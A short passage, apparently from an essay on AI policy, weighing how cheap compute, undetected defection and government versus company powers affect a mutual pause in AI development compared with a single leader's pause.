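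Cheap compute therefore weakens a mutual pause more than a lone leader's pause, largely because only a mutual pause is likely to last long enough for costs to fall very far. A mutual pause also depends on everyone's restraint. A lone leader expects others to keep working and can restart when they come close, whereas the members of a mutual pause may not know that anyone has broken it. But if the danger is one reckless system anywhere in the world, neither kind of pause protects against a small developer that nobody is watching, and having more chips doesn't make a leader safer from an accident elsewhere.

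Governments that pause together can do more about the problem than a lone company, because they can control chip production, inspect data centres, lower the limits and restrict research. Companies that pause together without their governments have none of these powers over outsiders. They could let evaluators into their own offices, but they could not inspect anyone else's data centres.
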